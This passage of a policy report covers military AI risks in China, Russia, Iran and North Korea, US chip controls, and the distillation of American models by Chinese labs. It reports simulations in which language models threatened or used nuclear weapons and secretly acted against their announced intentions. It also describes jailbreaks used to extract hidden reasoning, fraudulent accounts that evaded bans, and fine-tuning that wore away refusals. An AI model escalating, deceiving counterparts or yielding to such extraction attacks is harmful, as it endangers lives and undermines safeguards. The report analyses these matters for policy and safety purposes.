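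Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm is about 100 times as likely to be false as real, and the officer who sees it should doubt it. In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might rise to one in 1,000. An alarm would then be ten times as likely to be real as false, so leaders would have good reason to believe it at a time when a mistake would do the most harm.

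AI might reduce false alarms by comparing data from many sensors. But nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack to train a model on, so developers must rely on simulations. Keeping a person in charge of the launch decision doesn't remove the problem, because, as the Jamestown Foundation points out, a state can still use AI in many parts of its nuclear command, from early-warning data to targeting. The Pentagon says China is moving toward a posture in which it would launch on warning of an attack, before the enemy's missiles land. China's leaders would then have less time to discover a false alarm.

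Military cyber tools can spread beyond their targets. In 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, destructive software aimed at Ukraine. It also disabled companies elsewhere, including the American drugmaker Merck, and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. NotPetya followed fixed instructions, but an AI agent that chooses its own route could enter a hospital or missile-warning network that its operators never meant to reach. If the agent worked at the speed of the ARTEX agents described earlier, a supervisor would have less than two and a half seconds to check each command.

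Errors are especially hard to catch when both sides use automated systems. For example, an American patrol drone might turn sharply to avoid a Chinese one, and the Chinese software might classify the turn as an attack. Each system would then react to the other. Both may be following their rules correctly, so neither operator would see a fault in his own system. An article in China-US Focus argues that an automated battlefield could move too fast for human commanders and turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that is hard to contain.

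### The American standard

An assessor who calls a rival's controls inadequate needs a standard to compare them with. The American standard for weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that these weapons allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although it is commonly described as doing so.

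Developers must test an autonomous weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and the weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request instructions from the operator. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. Some systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it for urgent military need.

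The directive excludes cyber tools and does not govern software that only advises a commander, so it sets a standard for only some of the uses described above. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States, Russia and China, have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

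American safeguards are also under pressure. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon, in its January 2026 AI strategy, judged moving too slowly to be a greater risk than moving imperfectly. After Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Assessors should therefore measure rivals against the directive's requirements without assuming that the United States always meets them.

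### What China's armed forces are buying

Probasco and colleagues drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to predict world events from news and other public data. Such software could misclassify a routine American statement as a signal of war, or rely on false reports planted online. The Decoder, reporting on thousands of PLA procurement documents, describes drone swarms intended to identify, track and attack targets on their own.

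The CSET researchers say the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. This is a bad sign for human control, because an officer who needs the software's judgment is poorly placed to overrule it. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI 2025), an American think tank, describes China using AI wargames and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience, and warns that relying on them for command creates significant risks.

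The requests point more to experimentation than to finished weapons. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system.

Some newer procurement requests name commercial models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so this is a tiny share of military buying. Counts differ, with DroneXL (2025) reporting a dozen tenders that name DeepSeek and one that names Alibaba's Qwen. According to the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters could not verify all the tenders behind the research.

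An error could do much more harm in some of these uses than in others. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents and analyze flight paths, and another for a system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A military unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that would connect to DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". A wrong order to a group of unmanned vehicles may be harder to correct than a mistranslation.

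In an investigation carried by TechCentral, Reuters reviewed Chinese papers, patents and tenders but could not establish whether all the products they described had been built. CNAS judges that Chinese models are already good enough for some intelligence and planning work but too immature for wider military use, because they perform poorly when links are jammed or sensors are damaged. China has published no equivalent of the American directive, so outsiders cannot tell what tests a drone-control system must pass or whether a person has to approve its attacks.

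### What Chinese officers write

Chinese military researchers have described the reliability problem. Cheung and Lau cite experts at the PLA's artillery and air defense academy, who found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small drones. They considered V3 more suitable, but said it reasons less deeply and sometimes produces unstable or high-risk outputs, such as "over-aggressive target assignments". R1 and V3 have the same number of parameters, so the experts may have been discussing smaller versions. Other defense institutes reported fluctuating response times, results they could not reliably reproduce on a strained network, and tests with too few samples.

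The remedies that supporters propose do not address all of these faults. Verification across several systems, watermarks to trace the model, and multifactor authentication could help prevent leaks and tampering, but a properly authenticated model can still choose the wrong target.

CSET's earlier *China's Military AI Roadblocks* drew on 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022. Many of the experts who wrote them feared that untrustworthy AI would kill civilians, fire on friendly forces or escalate a war. According to Lawfare, some of these scholars appear to disagree with established Chinese military theory, which holds that China can control escalation and even benefit from it. Lawfare adds that the articles are not authoritative PLA guidance. The articles show that some Chinese experts understand the danger, but not that commanders have acted on their advice.

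The army's official newspaper, PLA Daily, also insists on human command. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quotes its New Year's Day article, which argued for AI "enhancing rather than replacing human agency". The South China Morning Post describes another PLA Daily article that warns about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. In a headquarters, such a model could distort an assessment to support the plan the commander already prefers. This makes automation bias worse, because the commander mistakes his own opinion, repeated by the model, for independent confirmation.

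PLA Daily's view deserves some weight. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, another of its articles, notes that editors review the newspaper's contents for alignment with military and party positions. But a newspaper article does not impose a testing requirement on weapons. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) doubts that the PLA can keep its promise to leave final authority with human commanders. In *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, Liu reported in April 2026 that PLA Daily had also urged the army to adopt AI faster.

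### Simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models would advise a government in a nuclear crisis. Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a named country and chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. Varying the country and wording across all the scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total.

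In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Z.ai's GLM). Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. The next table shows how consistent the models were.

| Model | Developer's country | All five answers the same | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
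|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 25% | 42% |
| GLM-4.7 | China | 31% | 34% |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 37% | 27% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | China | 49% | 17% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 36% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 47% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | United States | 72% | 13% |

On 42% of escalation prompts, DeepSeek chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so two officers asking it the same question could get opposite advice on whether to threaten a nuclear strike. DeepSeek chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often when added sentences said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. The Chinese models were less consistent on average, but one of them, ERNIE, was among the more consistent models and chose nuclear options least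 often, so Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the developers' country.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in 95% of the games. Claude crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession.

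GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Even so, a model that seems cautious in a test without time pressure could behave very differently in a crisis.

The simulation also included random accidents that replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the player who had the accident knew about it, so the opponent could not tell a mistake from a deliberate attack. Accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both times by escalating an already extreme action that GPT-5.2 had chosen. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

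These rates poorly predict what a real command system would do. Jensen and colleagues say that their multiple-choice format does not approximate real use, since a model could not consult allies or ask for more information. When they offered "None of the above" in a small follow-up test, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The researchers also had no human experts answer the same questions, so nobody knows whether people would have threatened nuclear force more or less often. Payne's games had winners, which may have encouraged the models to press an advantage.

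A working system would also have its own instructions and intelligence data, and officers who could reject its advice. Chinese officers would presumably use it in Chinese, but Jensen and colleagues tested only in English. They cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Payne tested no Chinese models, and newer versions have replaced several of the models in both studies.

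Inconsistency between runs is more likely to carry over to a military system than any particular escalation rate. A command system built on an inconsistent model will probably be inconsistent too, unless its designers compensate, for example by running each question many times and showing officers how much the answers vary. An assessor who obtains a Chinese military system should likewise repeat each question and measure the variation before judging whether the system is aggressive.

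### Russia

Of the four countries, Russia has the most combat experience with drones that may select their own targets. US intelligence agencies described Russia as a pioneer in using AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones, in their 2025 threat assessment, according to Defense One. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of a Russian attack drone called the V2U, which it said could search for and select targets on its own. The drone carried a small Chinese-made computer built around a processing module from the American company Nvidia. It could navigate by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which helps when jamming blocks satellite signals.

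Investigators can learn much more from recovered hardware about what a drone could do than about what it did. A module like the V2U's is powerful enough to recognize vehicles in video, but it may have been installed only for navigation. Investigators cannot tell from the module whether an operator chose the target before the drone lost contact, or how often the software chose wrongly. Ukraine also has an interest in drawing attention to foreign parts in Russian weapons. If investigators recovered the software intact, they could run it on test images and measure its mistakes, much as CAISI tests a downloaded model.

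Onboard target selection would not in itself put Russia below the American standard, because the directive permits it, and Ukraine is developing similar drones. Whether Russia meets the standard depends on whether it tests the drones realistically, limits where and for how long they can search for targets, and trains crews to keep them away from civilians. The public record does not show whether it does. The most direct danger is to Americans working in Ukraine, though Russia could also export the technology.

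Russia has Perimeter, a Soviet-era system designed to pass on nuclear launch orders if an attack destroys the country's leadership. By most accounts people still have to carry out the launch, and there is no public evidence that the system uses modern AI. Perimeter would be dangerous if faulty sensors reported a nuclear attack while commanders were out of contact.

### Iran and North Korea

Iranian commanders have claimed that some of their missiles use AI, but they have published no test results. In Iran's best-documented targeting error, a human air defense crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran in January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. All 176 people on board were killed. Iranian investigators blamed a misaligned radar and a crew that fired without permission from its commanders. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to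 decide. Better software might have recognized the airliner, but if the software had made a mistake, a crew with the same poor communications would have had little chance to correct it.

In March 2025, North Korean state media reported that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of attack drones equipped with AI. The photographs showed drones striking targets, but not whether software or an operator had selected the targets.

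North Korea's nuclear policy is better documented. North Korea is not among the seven states that Jensen and colleagues list as having promised human control over nuclear use. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatically" may refer to orders that officers already hold rather than to a computer. Either way, a false report of an attack on the leadership could lead to a nuclear launch, with little time to correct it.

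## Limiting access to chips and to American model outputs

The U.S. government has some control over the advanced chips and AI model outputs that Chinese developers get from the United States, but it cannot make a foreign company test its models or a foreign army supervise its drones. Restricting access to chips and outputs can slow a rival, but it does not add safeguards to any system. The case for these restrictions therefore depends on whether slowing a rival makes Americans safer.

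### What the chip controls cover

The current controls on AI chips date from October 2022. The Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Since 2023, exporters have needed a license to sell China a data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more, such as Nvidia's H100, which scores about 15,800.

Other rules limit China's ability to make such chips itself. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

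In January 2026, the Trump administration loosened the rules for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* explains that officials now judge licence applications case by case, whereas before they presumed they would refuse them. The change has had little direct effect because Beijing prefers its companies to buy Chinese chips. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reported that this was still the case in September.

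Chinese companies seem more eager to buy American chips than their government is to let them. 80,000 Hours says that after Beijing told them to hold off on the H200, they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year to use for AI. The cards were made for gaming and design work and fall just under the export limits.

### Smuggling, renting and chip location

One smuggling network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips, sometimes replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Lohn estimates that the whole trade is worth billions of dollars. A senior American official said in February that the government believes DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, which are faster than the H200 and still restricted. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because it rests on intelligence.

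Enforcement can work if the countries along smuggling routes cooperate. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes, so smuggling probably fell by no more than 80%.

Representatives Foster and Huizenga proposed a bill in 2025 to collect location data on exported chips. One way to estimate a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server. The server sends a random message, which the chip signs with a secret key in its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could not make it seem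 closer without extracting the key. If a chip sold to a Malaysian data center stopped answering a server in Singapore, inspectors could start by checking that data center.

Lohn thinks chips are valuable enough to justify some burden on chip designers, even if smugglers find ways around the checks. He also says the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls, lacks money.

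Location checks would not affect renting, which 80,000 Hours considers the largest channel, because rented chips stay where their owner says they are. The export rules don't stop a Chinese company from using restricted chips in a data center abroad. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rents from the American company Oracle. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding training data, which could have taken months to send over the internet. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model.

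### How much the controls slow Chinese training

The Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank cited earlier on Huawei's output, has estimated the effect of China's shortage of computing power. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes the estimate. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, including what Chinese labs rent abroad. Given how ability has grown with compute in the past, that ratio alone should put China about 13 months behind. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months:

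expected lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

By this rule, if Chinese labs doubled their compute and American labs' compute stayed the same, the expected lead would fall to a little under ten months. The result depends heavily on the ratio of American to Chinese compute. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. That ratio of roughly five to one implies a lead of only about eight months. Both figures can be right because the Federal Reserve compared countries and IFP compared leading labs.

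The controls explain only part of the gap in compute. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have fewer chips even without the controls. But Chinese companies have trained models on gaming cards and carried hard drives to Malaysia, which they would have little reason to do if they could easily buy better chips at home. This is good evidence that the controls raise costs and cause delay, but it doesn't show how long the delay is.

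The controls may also speed up American AI. Amazon says it will not have enough computing power to meet its customers' demand this year or next, so an American company will probably buy a chip that Nvidia can't sell to China. This widens the American lead, but it is a drawback for anyone who worries about accidents with American AI.

### How distillation works

A Chinese developer can partly make up for its lack of chips by using the outputs of stronger American models to train its own. It sends the stronger model a large set of questions in an area it wants to improve, such as repairing software, then records the answers and discards the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests. It then trains its own model to produce answers like those it kept. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's work, which Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude.

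A record of the stronger model's reasoning is more useful for distillation than the answer alone because it shows how to reach the answer. American companies therefore hide most of that reasoning. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, distillers respond with jailbreaks that ask the model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given.

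Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It later attributed 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Many buyers use "transfer stations," gray-market services that resell access to American models.

IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that China should lose for lack of compute. By the rule above, that is equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips. IFP based its estimate partly on DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, but ChinaTalk calls the evidence scarce, and other estimates vary widely.

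The companies' defenses have improved. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that they have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Both figures are the companies' own, and neither reflects a large gap in the defenses. When a model writes software, the customer sees the code and most of the steps taken to produce it, and can test the result. A Chinese lab can train on that record even without the hidden reasoning. Coding is also closely related to hacking, the ability that worries American officials most, so the defenses may protect that ability least.

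### The memorandum and the advisory

The White House made the accusation mentioned earlier in a memorandum, NSTM-4, which its science office sent to the heads of federal departments on 23 April 2026 (summarized in Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*). Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate, and develop good defensive practices, according to the trade magazine Security Management. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also suggested abilities built on distillation might not last as defenses improve.

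Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese labs. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* called for specific ways to hold companies accountable and for a link to chip access. The day before the memorandum, a House committee had advanced a bill to create a public list of offenders and authorize sanctions, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. NDTV reports that by September the administration had imposed no sanctions or trade restrictions over distillation. Lohn says existing laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage may not prohibit distillation.

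The National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI made more detailed accusations on 8 September in a joint advisory (AA26-251A). They named six companies and said distillation was "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. The table combines the claims reported by The Next Web and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

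| Company | Main American targets | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, from late 2024 | V3 and R1; reasoning, writing and agents |
| Moonshot | Claude, GPT and Gemini, from mid-2025 | Kimi K2 and K3; software and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5, late 2025 | Qwen; customer service and agents |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | M2; reasoning |
| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5, late 2025 to early 2026 | Step 4; coding and agents |
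| Z.ai | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, by mid-2026 | Reasoning |

The agencies support these claims by naming the targeted models, saying when the campaigns took place and describing the techniques. Reports on the advisory mention no account records or matching answers that an outsider could check. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, says the agencies provided no evidence. This is too dismissive, because the claims are specific and agree with what American companies have reported. But the agencies probably got much of their information from those companies, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

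SecureWorld says DeepSeek's campaign helped train V3 and R1, and lists Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among its targets. DeepSeek had released V3 and R1 by January 2025, before any of those three models was available, so their answers could only have gone into later versions. DeepSeek might have used GPT-4 for the originals, but most of the listed models came too late to explain the shock of January 2025.

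The claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5 could be true, but the dates limit how much of the training Fable 5 could have influenced. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five weeks would be enough to influence the last stages of training, but not the months of basic training before them. A distiller can move quickly, since the advisory says MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours.

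The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that the agencies infer this and present no direct evidence that the state ordered or coordinated the campaigns.

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and said American companies also distill, including from Chinese models, according to a translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The charge of a double standard has some merit, particularly because American developers face lawsuits for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes. But DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly lets others distill it, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what the Chinese companies allegedly did with false accounts.

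### Whether distillation leaves safeguards behind

Just Security says that distillation can produce capable models with weaker limits on their use. This is certainly true of system-level safeguards, which nobody can copy by recording a model's answers. It is less clear-cut for refusals, because they are among the answers a student model can learn from.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) took a small Llama 2 model that Meta had already trained to refuse dangerous requests and trained it further on Alpaca, a set of ordinary questions answered by an OpenAI model. The share of dangerous test requests to which the model gave harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Training on helpful answers weakened the model's refusals even though nobody had tried to remove them.

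Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. DeepSeek had trained a Llama model on R1's answers to improve its reasoning, and the resulting model was less safe than Meta's own version. R1 is a Chinese model and was itself fairly weak at refusing harmful requests, so the result doesn't show what a model would learn from Claude's answers.

Other studies found that safe behavior does transfer. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added a few hundred dangerous requests to a student model's training data, each paired with a safe reply written by an OpenAI model. These examples made up about 3% of the data and made the student much safer. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models on ChatGPT's answers. The students picked up ChatGPT's style and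 became less toxic, but they gained little in factual ability. This is almost the reverse of the popular claim that students copy a model's abilities but not its safe behavior.

All of these models were far smaller than Kimi K3, and modern distillers are much better at copying a model's abilities. Still, the studies suggest that refusals are easy to copy and that a distilled model loses them mainly when its developer leaves them out of the training data. A developer who wants a model that programs better will ask the original model about programming, and may discard any refusals as useless. Z.ai appears on the agencies' list, yet CAISI found that its GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests. Blocking distillation would slow the spread of AI capabilities, but it would not make Chinese developers more careful, and it would cut them off from a source of good refusals.

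### A model of competing developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), an Oxford University paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, gives a mathematical version of the argument that a bigger American lead makes everyone safer. In its model, several teams compete to build an AI so powerful that only the first one matters. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

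A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that there are two teams, each knows the other's ability, and the leader is ahead by d. The follower can win only by taking fewer precautions than s − d, so victory is worth at most s − d to it. If it accepts defeat, it gets s × (1 − e). It will therefore stay behind as long as

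s × (1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d ÷ e

The leader can safely take precautions (s) up to its lead (d) divided by the enmity between the competitors (e). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses s = 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows s = 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. Halving enmity therefore helps as much as doubling the lead. Once the lead equals the enmity, the leader can take every precaution, and a larger lead does not reduce the risk further.

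More surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. Take two bitter rivals (e = 1) whose abilities can fall anywhere from 0 to 2 with equal likelihood. If neither knows even its own ability, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If each knows both, it is about 42%, because two teams that can see they are close have the most reason to cut corners. (With milder enmity and smaller differences in ability, knowing both can be safer than knowing only one's own, but for two teams complete ignorance is never worse than either.)

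This is a reason to be careful about announcing that China has almost caught up, but a poor reason to stop testing Chinese AI, because the theoretical model leaves out the purpose of testing. In the real world, AI that comes second still matters, and a hospital can prepare for a dangerous open-weight model only if someone has examined it.

Limiting China may do little to make American labs more cautious. In the model, the leader's caution depends on its distance from its nearest rival, and an American lab's nearest rival is another American lab. Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, yet several American developers weakened their pledges to pause. Holding China further back would not change how closely OpenAI and Anthropic compete.

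### How large a lead is enough

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must now slow the growth of AI ability so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that, after the attack on Hugging Face, he fears a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking coordination with authoritarian governments.

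The second step depends on how far democracies lead authoritarian states. Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible and asks Washington to restrict access to chips and stop unauthorized distillation. Anthropic, his company, would gain commercially from both measures, although he also proposes limits that would bind it.

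Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, replies that nobody says how large the lead has to be. She asked people in Washington who favored tighter controls, "How far ahead is far ahead?", and none had a clear answer. If the United States always wants a larger lead, it will never use the one it has to work on safety.

Qian thinks anxiety, more than measurement, leads people to keep changing how they judge China's position in AI. When tests show China behind, people point to some other advantage, such as its electricity supply or returning scientists. But two-thirds of the electricity goes to industry, and none of it replaces missing chips. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

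Her argument doesn't show that the lead is useless, and Amodei can reasonably say that a country needs a lead before it can use one to slow down. But it does show that his proposal doesn't specify how much is enough. In the mathematical model, enough is a definite amount, d = e. A government that wanted to use its lead could also name an amount, for example by agreeing in advance to slow down for three months whenever independent tests put the lead above six months. President Trump shows no interest in such a trade. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

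### What a slowdown would cost

A slowdown by American developers reduces their lead less if the rival depends on American work. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the lead is six months and the slowdown sets American developers back four. If the rival is independent, it keeps moving at full speed and the lead falls to two months. If half of the rival's progress depends on American outputs, the rival loses two months as well, and the lead falls only to four.

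lead afterwards = lead before − American delay × (1 − dependent share)

| American delay | Lead if the rival is independent | Lead if half its progress is dependent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | None | 3 months |
| 12 months | Rival leads by 6 months | None |

The calculation assumes that the rival slows down at once. But it could keep learning from models that American companies have already released, so the lead would shrink more in the first months of a slowdown than in later ones. The true dependent share is also unknown. IFP's estimate that distillation closes half the gap describes how much closer Chinese models are at a given moment, not how much slower they would improve if American models stopped improving.

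ChinaTalk nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion by different reasoning. It estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind today and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. According to ChinaTalk, a slowdown that limited American compute would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it. By the earlier rule, giving up half their compute would set American labs back about three months.

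American companies could also keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. Chinese labs would then have less to copy, so the true gap might not shrink. The delay would help defenders repair their software, but it would not prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

Blocking distillation would lengthen the American lead, but it would also make Chinese labs less dependent on American models, so each month of American slowdown would shorten the lead by more. If the lead were 13 months and Chinese labs were independent, a four-month slowdown would still leave nine months. The lead would grow to 13 months only gradually, because Chinese labs would keep what they had already learned.

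### The costs of holding a rival back

Hiding an American model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy through distillation, but it also takes away one way for customers and outside researchers to see why the model did something. The September advisory recommends that companies quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers, while telling legitimate researchers about any change. The Next Web points out that some of the suspects will be ordinary customers, who will have no way of knowing that their answers are worse. A hospital or bank that sends unusually many requests, for example, could get less reliable work.

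Chip controls give China a strong reason to make its own chips. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 suggests that it will accept a shortage now to become independent later. If it succeeds, Washington will have less influence over Chinese AI just as the systems become more dangerous, and Huawei will have more to sell abroad. NDTV reports that Huawei has already bid to build data centers for the Egyptian government. But Beijing began pursuing self-sufficiency in chips well before 2022, so ending the controls would probably slow this effort without stopping it.

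Beijing can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, the metals used in precision-guided missiles and drones. NDTV describes this power as the main limit on how hard Washington can push. The two governments' trade truce has already weakened the chip controls. As part of it, the United States suspended until November 2026 a rule that would have automatically extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a restricted one. Without that rule, a restricted company can avoid the controls by setting up a new subsidiary within weeks.

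The harm to cooperation on safety is harder to measure. When Amodei called for a slowdown and new limits on China in the same essay, Beijing treated the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese officials who share his worry about losing control of AI would find it harder to support him in public. But China's Commerce Ministry offered talks between the governments when it threatened countermeasures over distillation, so the dispute has not ended official contact.

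If Washington added DeepSeek or Moonshot to its export blacklist, cautious lawyers might tell American scientists to stop discussing test results with that company. Just Security proposes a written exemption for talks on AI safety and risk. The United States would give up very little, since methods for preventing accidents are among the few things it should want Chinese labs to copy.

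## Protecting American systems and responding to an incident

Washington can decide which models American agencies, and perhaps American companies, may use, even though it can't make a Chinese developer test its models. Such rules protect people who would otherwise have run a banned model, but they don't stop an attacker abroad from downloading the weights and running them on his own machines. Vapor Panda could have carried out its October campaign with DeepSeek's model even if nobody in the United States had been using DeepSeek.

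### Five choices about use at home

An American who uses a Chinese model runs different risks from one whom hackers attack with it. People who type into the developer's online service send their words to servers in China. A company that runs the model as an agent may find that an outsider has hijacked it. A programmer may install faulty code that the model wrote, and a business that builds a product on the model could lose access to later versions if Beijing restricts exports. The government has five broad choices:

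| Choice | Harm it prevents | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | None, though businesses and defenders keep a cheap tool | All of the above |
| Allow with tests | Hijacking and faulty code, as far as tests can find them | Behavior that appears only in conditions nobody tested |
| Bar from government | Leaks of government data and weak points in government software | The same problems in private companies |
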